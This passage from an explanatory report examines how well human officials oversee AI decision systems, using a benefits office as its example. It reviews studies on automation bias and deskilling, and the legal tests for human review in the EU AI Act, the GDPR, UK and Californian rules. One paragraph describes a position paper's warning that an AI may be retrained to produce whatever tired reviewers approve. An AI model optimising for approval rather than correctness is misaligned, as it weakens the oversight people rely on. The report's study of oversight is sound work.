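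*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested whether professionals make less effort when their AI is better. 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications with the help of an AI whose accuracy was randomly assigned. Recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time on the applications, followed its recommendations more readily and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. It appeared within a single short job, so reviewers' attention may be low from the first week, not only after months of good results.

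Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants had no AI and the others could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

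People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were more confident than people without AI (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

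The 79.8% figure probably exaggerates how often the AI changed people's answers for the worse. Many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, since those without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

In a third experiment, with 450 people, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither the incentives nor the feedback, and followed its right answers slightly more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Both groups also attempted one puzzle without AI, and the incentives and feedback raised accuracy there too, from 42% to 64%. Wrong advice left people with incentives and feedback about 19 percentage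 points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points in the other group. That difference may be chance, but it gives no sign that incentives and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

### Whether unaided skill fades

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen and then used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

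Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

However, the two groups contained different patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of patients in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those examined with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that nobody recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of patients. The centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which could happen by chance if those rates were unusually high to begin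 with. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how much they found.

Randomised trials had found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, but in the second period these doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with its help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looks good in trials partly because it has made doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, and the data are compatible with both explanations.

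A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
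|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a moderate loss is possible. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

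The studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the decline may disappear once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, and cite an experiment in which people found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support.

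New staff may never acquire the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomised 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group finished the task only slightly faster, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who asked the AI for explanations, or otherwise tried to understand its code, tended to learn more than those who let it do all the work. However, they had chosen how to use it, so they may have been keener learners. The quiz tested immediate learning, so it doesn't show what the programmers would have known after several months in a job.

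A benefits office might have new officials decide whole claims themselves before they start reviewing the system's recommendations. Someone who has never worked out an income from payslips and bank statements will find it hard to see where the system went wrong.

### Doctors who did not learn from recoveries

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people notice a faulty system once they see how its decisions turn out. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

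The AI's labels did not predict which patients the drug would help. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
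| Useful drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Useful drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians believed in a difference between "highly sensitive" and "less sensitive" patients that did not exist, and in the second experiment they also believed in a useless drug. Their treatment choices made the first error harder to notice. On average, a physician in the first experiment left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to judge how such patients do without the drug. But the physicians could have compared the patients they treated. About 70% recovered in both groups (about 19 of 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 12 of 17 "less sensitive" ones).

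Following the label at first was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and had no reason to think that the AI was untested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors usually do well to trust established classifications. This is a better excuse for the physicians' treatment decisions than for their ratings of the drug's effect, which they gave after seeing 60 recoveries or failures. The experiments had no group without labels and no group with labels from a human expert, so they can't show that physicians trust AI in particular too much. An earlier study by the same team had similar results with lay people.

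A benefits official has even less to learn from, because she hears about outcomes late or never. If she confirms every refusal that the system labels "high risk of fraud", she never finds out how many of those applicants were honest.

### Drift that no single official can see

Suppose the system's error rate rises from 10% to 13%. If an official checks 175 files a week, they would contain about 23 errors instead of 17 or 18. Even at the 10% rate, the weekly number varies by chance from about 10 to 25, so she couldn't detect the change even if she caught every error. The files of ten officials together would contain about 228 errors instead of 175, and at the old rate chance would rarely take the total above 200. It's unrealistic to rely on individual officials to report such a change, especially as few of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment noticed a far worse decline.

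Drift can also affect only a few applicants. Suppose a supermarket chain redesigns its payslips, and the system starts reading the total for the year as one month's pay. Forty of the chain's part-time workers apply in the next month, and the system wrongly recommends refusing them all. Each of the ten officials sees about four of these files and corrects one or two, so none has much reason to suspect a pattern. An analyst who sorts all 16 corrections by employer can find the cause in an afternoon and have the office reopen the other 24 claims.

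The analyst can also watch figures that are available the next day and don't require anyone to know the right answer, such as the share of claims the system refuses, its average confidence and the number of documents it can't read. These figures may change even when the system is working properly, for instance if a factory closes and many people with good claims apply at once. They may also stay the same when accuracy falls, as confidence did in the earlier benefit rules example, so the office still needs its random sample.

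It can't use its officials' rate of agreement with the system instead, because that rate rises when officials pay less attention, which makes the system appear to have improved. In the January figures, officials override 58 of 1,000 recommendations and agree with 94.2%. If they pay less attention and catch only 20% of the errors, they override 38 and agree with 96.2%.

The damage can spread if developers retrain the system on the officials' decisions. The training data would then include 60 wrong recommendations from January and 80 from July, all marked as correct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of a loop in which tired people approve an AI's output and developers then train it to produce more of whatever gets approved. Their position paper presents this loop as a risk, without evidence that it has happened in a working system.

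### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also recommend training people to recognise typical AI errors and their own lapses of attention. They based these proposals on earlier research but did not test whether the proposals keep reviewers attentive or skilled.

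Unaided practice may not be enough to preserve reviewers' skill. In the Polish study, doctors still performed 47% of colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it. An office still needs unaided cases to tell skill loss from inattention. They add little work if they come from the files the office already needs for its random sample.

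Rotation probably does more for attention than for skill. An official who reviews AI decisions from Monday to Thursday and decides claims from scratch on Friday gets a change of task as well as some practice. But the evidence discussed here includes no trial of rotation among people who review AI decisions. An office that tries it should therefore start with half its officials and compare their catch rates with the others'.

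Feedback has better support, although Shaw and Nave's experiment combined it with payment. The physicians' results suggest that seeing outcomes one at a time may not be enough. An office could instead compare outcomes across groups of cases. For example, it might tell officials that it reopened 40 refusals of supermarket workers and found 30 of them wrong, compared with 8 of 40 other refusals. Officials could then see the pattern without having to remember 80 files. The feedback should also include cases where officials wrongly overrode the system, or they may learn only to override more.

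*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. In Skitka's flight experiment, explaining the two kinds of error beforehand did not reduce errors of omission. Training should therefore include files in which the system flagged nothing despite a problem, such as an expired medical certificate. The office would also have to update the examples as the system's errors change, because officials trained on last year's back payments may not look for this year's misread payslips.

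Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the reviewers. Warning signs include review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes are higher. An official who used to phone employers about ten refusals a week and now phones about none may have stopped investigating, or she may have learned to find the answer in the tax records. A missed seeded error is more direct evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest it could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

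Monitoring officials' review times and phone calls is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Officials who know that short review times look bad can leave a file open while they do something else. An office would get more accurate data by reporting times and calls for the whole team and using individual results only to offer help.

### Skills that may no longer be needed

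People may learn how far to trust AI, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an AI agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reply for agents, but it is weaker for a benefits office, where the official has several days to compare a recommendation with the file.

An office also doesn't have to preserve every skill. Officials who once added up payslips by hand can leave the arithmetic to software, and no applicant suffers if the officials get slower at it. Some people expect oversight itself to become obsolete as AI improves. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that regulations require oversight now. But a required review isn't necessarily useful. If a system were right 99.5% of the time, an official's catch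 rate would have to be more than 199 times her false-override rate for her review to improve accuracy. Few people could achieve that, so the office would have little reason to keep all its officials in practice.

But the office would have to know that the system was still right 99.5% of the time. It would need people to work out the right answers in the random sample without relying on the system, and to decide claims when the rules change or the system fails. Oversight suffers if these people lose a skill they need for this work. The office might need five such experts instead of fifty, but they would have to decide whole claims regularly and train their successors. They can let a computer add €600 and €1,200, as long as they remember that a back payment doesn't count as income.

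## What the law counts as human review

Most legal tests for human review concern the reviewer's authority, knowledge and conduct, and rarely whether she catches errors. So even if an office found that five experts checking a random sample would protect applicants better than fifty officials signing every file, it would still need to know whether the law allows it to drop the signatures, and whether any it keeps count as review.

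### What the AI Act requires of the screen and the office

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that adding a human reviewer does not change the system's purpose.

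Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A screen with no way to reject a recommendation would clearly break this rule. The old benefits screen, with its twelve-field override form, is a harder case because the article doesn't limit how much effort an override may take. To find a breach, an inspector would have to argue that people can't oversee a system effectively when disagreeing with it takes four minutes, compared with three seconds to agree.

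Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. For example, the provider of the benefits system can put a warning in the manual, but the office sets the caseload. Awareness may not reduce the bias much anyway. In Skitka's flight experiment, explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced only one of them.

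According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

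The article does not mention time. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, which a manager could cite to defend a workload of 150 files a day. An applicant's lawyer could reply that an official without time to read the file lacks "necessary support". The lawyer's reading seems better, since training and authority are of little use to an official who doesn't have time to open the documents.

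Article 14 requires a second reviewer only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. For benefits refusals, the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk. This could include checking a sample, because the Act does not require a person to approve each output.

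### Later dates and unfinished guidance

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit, public benefits and justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

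A benefits office may have until 2 August 2030 to comply. That deadline applies to systems intended for public authorities, provided the office started using its system before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes the design. The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent.

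The European standard on human oversight was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The German standards body, DIN, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, with public comments open until 7 October. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard can be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The DIN draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, and it also covers overload and retrospective review. A duty to test for automation bias would improve on a duty to make people aware of it, but a provider's laboratory test can't show how officials behave in an office with a backlog.

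The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and mainly help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk. The Commission planned separate guidelines on the requirements themselves, and the July regulation requires these to cover deployers' duties too. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. The underlying difficulty, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), is that nobody has set a clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer sufficiently understands a system's limitations.

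### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

Data protection law already applies to the benefits office. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts and for decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. A decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22, which gives an office a reason to describe its process as human review.

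European data protection authorities said in joint guidelines from 2018 that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that the company had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

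In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (SCHUFA, C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely that person was to repay debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this, neither company would have had to account for the result, because the agency would not have made the decision and the bank would not have known how the agency had calculated the score.

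The court did not say how much reliance is too much. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. But careful officials using an excellent system would also agree with it nearly every time, so a court would need evidence of how the officials reached their decisions, such as which documents they opened and what happened when the recommendation was wrong.

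Article 22 can also favour the less accurate of two procedures. In the earlier example, the office got 926 of 1,000 claims right when the system alone decided the 700 it was confident about and officials decided the rest. It got 895 right when an official reviewed every claim. Reviewing every claim could satisfy Article 22, but the more accurate procedure produces 700 solely automated decisions and needs a law that permits them. Some countries have such laws. German social law, for example, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. An office with this kind of authorisation can openly leave some files unreviewed, as long as it provides the safeguards.

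### What an applicant can find out

Applicants can correct some errors that reviewers miss, provided they learn what the system did. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what they are entitled to know in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

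This kind of counterfactual explanation may be more useful to the applicant than to the official. Suppose the woman whose employer owed her €600 is told that she would have received the benefit if her monthly income had been €300 lower. She knows she earns €1,200 and that the limit is €1,500, so she can tell at once that the office has the wrong figure. The official doesn't know what she earns and has to find the mistake in the file.

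The GDPR's right to such information mainly covers solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people base on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this right will remain secondary to the one in the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It could still matter to applicants whose files an official reviewed, because the GDPR may give them no comparable right.

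The European consumer organisation BEUC wants these explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). A letter saying "an AI system assisted our official, who found your income too high" would fall short because it leaves out the income figure.

It is doubtful whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The article formally began to apply in August 2026, because the July regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

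### Tests in the United Kingdom and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with a new definition, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. In its 2023 guidance, the ICO already expected reviewers to weigh a recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to reject it.

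The Act also makes automation easier to justify. Organisations may make solely automated decisions in most cases if they tell people about the decision, let them make their case and give them access to a person who can reconsider it. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, must meet stricter conditions. A British benefits office could therefore find it fairly easy to automate the decision on a claim that depends only on income, but not on one that depends on a medical report.

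California's rules on automated decision-making, approved in September 2025, contain the most specific definition of human involvement. They apply to businesses that use the technology to make significant decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing. Businesses already using it must comply by January 2027. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision, reviews and analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business is using the technology without human involvement and must comply with the rules. The rules don't cover public benefits offices, but the definition is useful for checking human review there too.

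### The official with 2.8 minutes

In the table, the official who handles 150 files a day has 2.8 minutes for each, though a proper check takes 12. She is assumed to be trained and formally allowed to override the AI's decisions.

| Test | What it asks about | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | The office meets the first three, but the caseload may deny her the necessary support |
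| GDPR, Article 22 | A real influence on the decision | She passes on files she examines and probably fails on files she only signs |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement, considering the role of profiling | Much the same as under the GDPR |
| California's definition | Analysis of the output and other relevant information | She fails wherever she leaves a relevant document unread |

None of these tests sets a minimum review time, so whether a review passes depends on the claim. With the redesigned screen, the reviewer can check an income figure in 20 seconds, so 2.8 minutes may be plenty if the claim raises no other issue. It is not enough for a disability claim with three medical reports.

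The tests on automated decisions also apply to each decision separately. If the reviewer checks 35 files properly and signs the other 115 without doing so, those 115 do not count as reviewed. This would not be visible in an average of 2.8 minutes per file, so the office needs records of what she opened in each one. The logs it has to keep under Article 26 might provide some of these records.

A reviewer could satisfy all three parts of California's definition and still add more errors than she removes.

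### What the EU's data protection supervisor looks for

The EDPS considers oversight effective only if human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. It set out this standard in a 2025 paper that expressly offers no legal interpretation. The standard is stricter than any of the legal tests above. An office can find out whether it meets the standard only by measuring what its reviewers change.

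The paper lists assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of a reviewer. One is that a decision is not automated if a person makes it. Police in Durham, England, used a tool to classify suspects' risk of reoffending, and the officers who made the final decisions often followed its classification. When people rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS recommends presuming that it operates autonomously and adding safeguards. The benefits office could presume the same for any type of claim whose documents officials seldom open.

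Another assumption is that the reviewer's aims match the purpose of the review. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent out debt notices. According to the EDPS, employees who were supposed to validate the notices processed many without proper review because management had set volume targets. These employees could in theory override the system, so a legal test that considered only their formal authority would have missed the problem.

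The EDPS recommends regular external audits covering the interface, training, time and workplace culture, as well as how often people follow the system. One audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its assessment in 95% of cases. The paper treats this as a reason to ask whether officers exercised their own judgement.

For high-volume work such as welfare, the paper accepts reviewing a sample of decisions but warns that this usually happens after they have taken effect. A family whose case is not sampled may go without money while the office learns from other cases. The office can reduce this risk by sampling refusals before it sends the refusal letters, and by checking more of them where the system's confidence is low.

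### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that people be able to override an algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that the policies share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, requiring oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the presence of a reviewer reassures the public and gives the agency and the vendor someone to blame when something goes wrong.

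The first claim doesn't always hold, because the child protection workers in Allegheny County and the trainee teachers who judged first both resisted some wrong advice. But most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, so legislators can't assume that a reviewer will help.

The second claim requires only that an agency can point to a reviewer without showing what she achieves, so it can hold even if reviewers are useful. The EDPS gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch unsafe recommendations, but many doctors had neither the time nor enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

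Green proposes replacing human oversight with a two-stage process of institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review that case and decide whether to approve the system before the agency could use it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the approach promising. The AI Act takes only a small step in this direction. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures before first using it, but they need not prove that the measures work.

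Waiting for proof also has a drawback. If officials get 850 of 1,000 claims right without AI and would get 922 right with it, an office that decides 10,000 claims a year makes 720 extra mistakes during a year's delay. But the office can't know that second figure in advance, and the consultants who used GPT-4 did worse than those who worked alone. A small randomised trial would be a reasonable compromise, since it limits the harm from a bad system and produces the evidence that Green asks for. The office would also have to repeat the tests after approval.

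Most voters do not claim the benefit, so they may accept a system that saves money by wrongly refusing people who do. Public approval therefore can't replace an applicant's right to challenge a decision, though it can supplement that right.

Johann Laux (2023) shares these doubts about reviewers and proposes building institutions around them. Laux calls this approach institutionalised distrust and draws it from democratic theory. Voters don't assume that ministers are honest and competent, so constitutions provide for elections, courts and limited powers. According to the EDPS's summary of the proposal, organisations should justify their use of a system, set term limits for supervisory roles, involve several people in oversight, define each body's powers narrowly, let courts hear challenges and publish how oversight works, including test results.

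Several overseers may be harder to influence than one, but in Skitka's study pairs of students made as many errors as individuals, so the office should have its overseers judge separately. Fixed terms make sense for an auditor who might grow too close to the provider, but they would be wasteful for officials who need years to learn how to read a medical report.

Publishing test results would do the most to connect the legal criteria with the evidence. At present, an applicant who claims that nobody really reviewed her file has to argue from a signature and perhaps a log. If the office had to publish a catch rate of 5%, she could show the court that the official's review was unlikely to have protected her.
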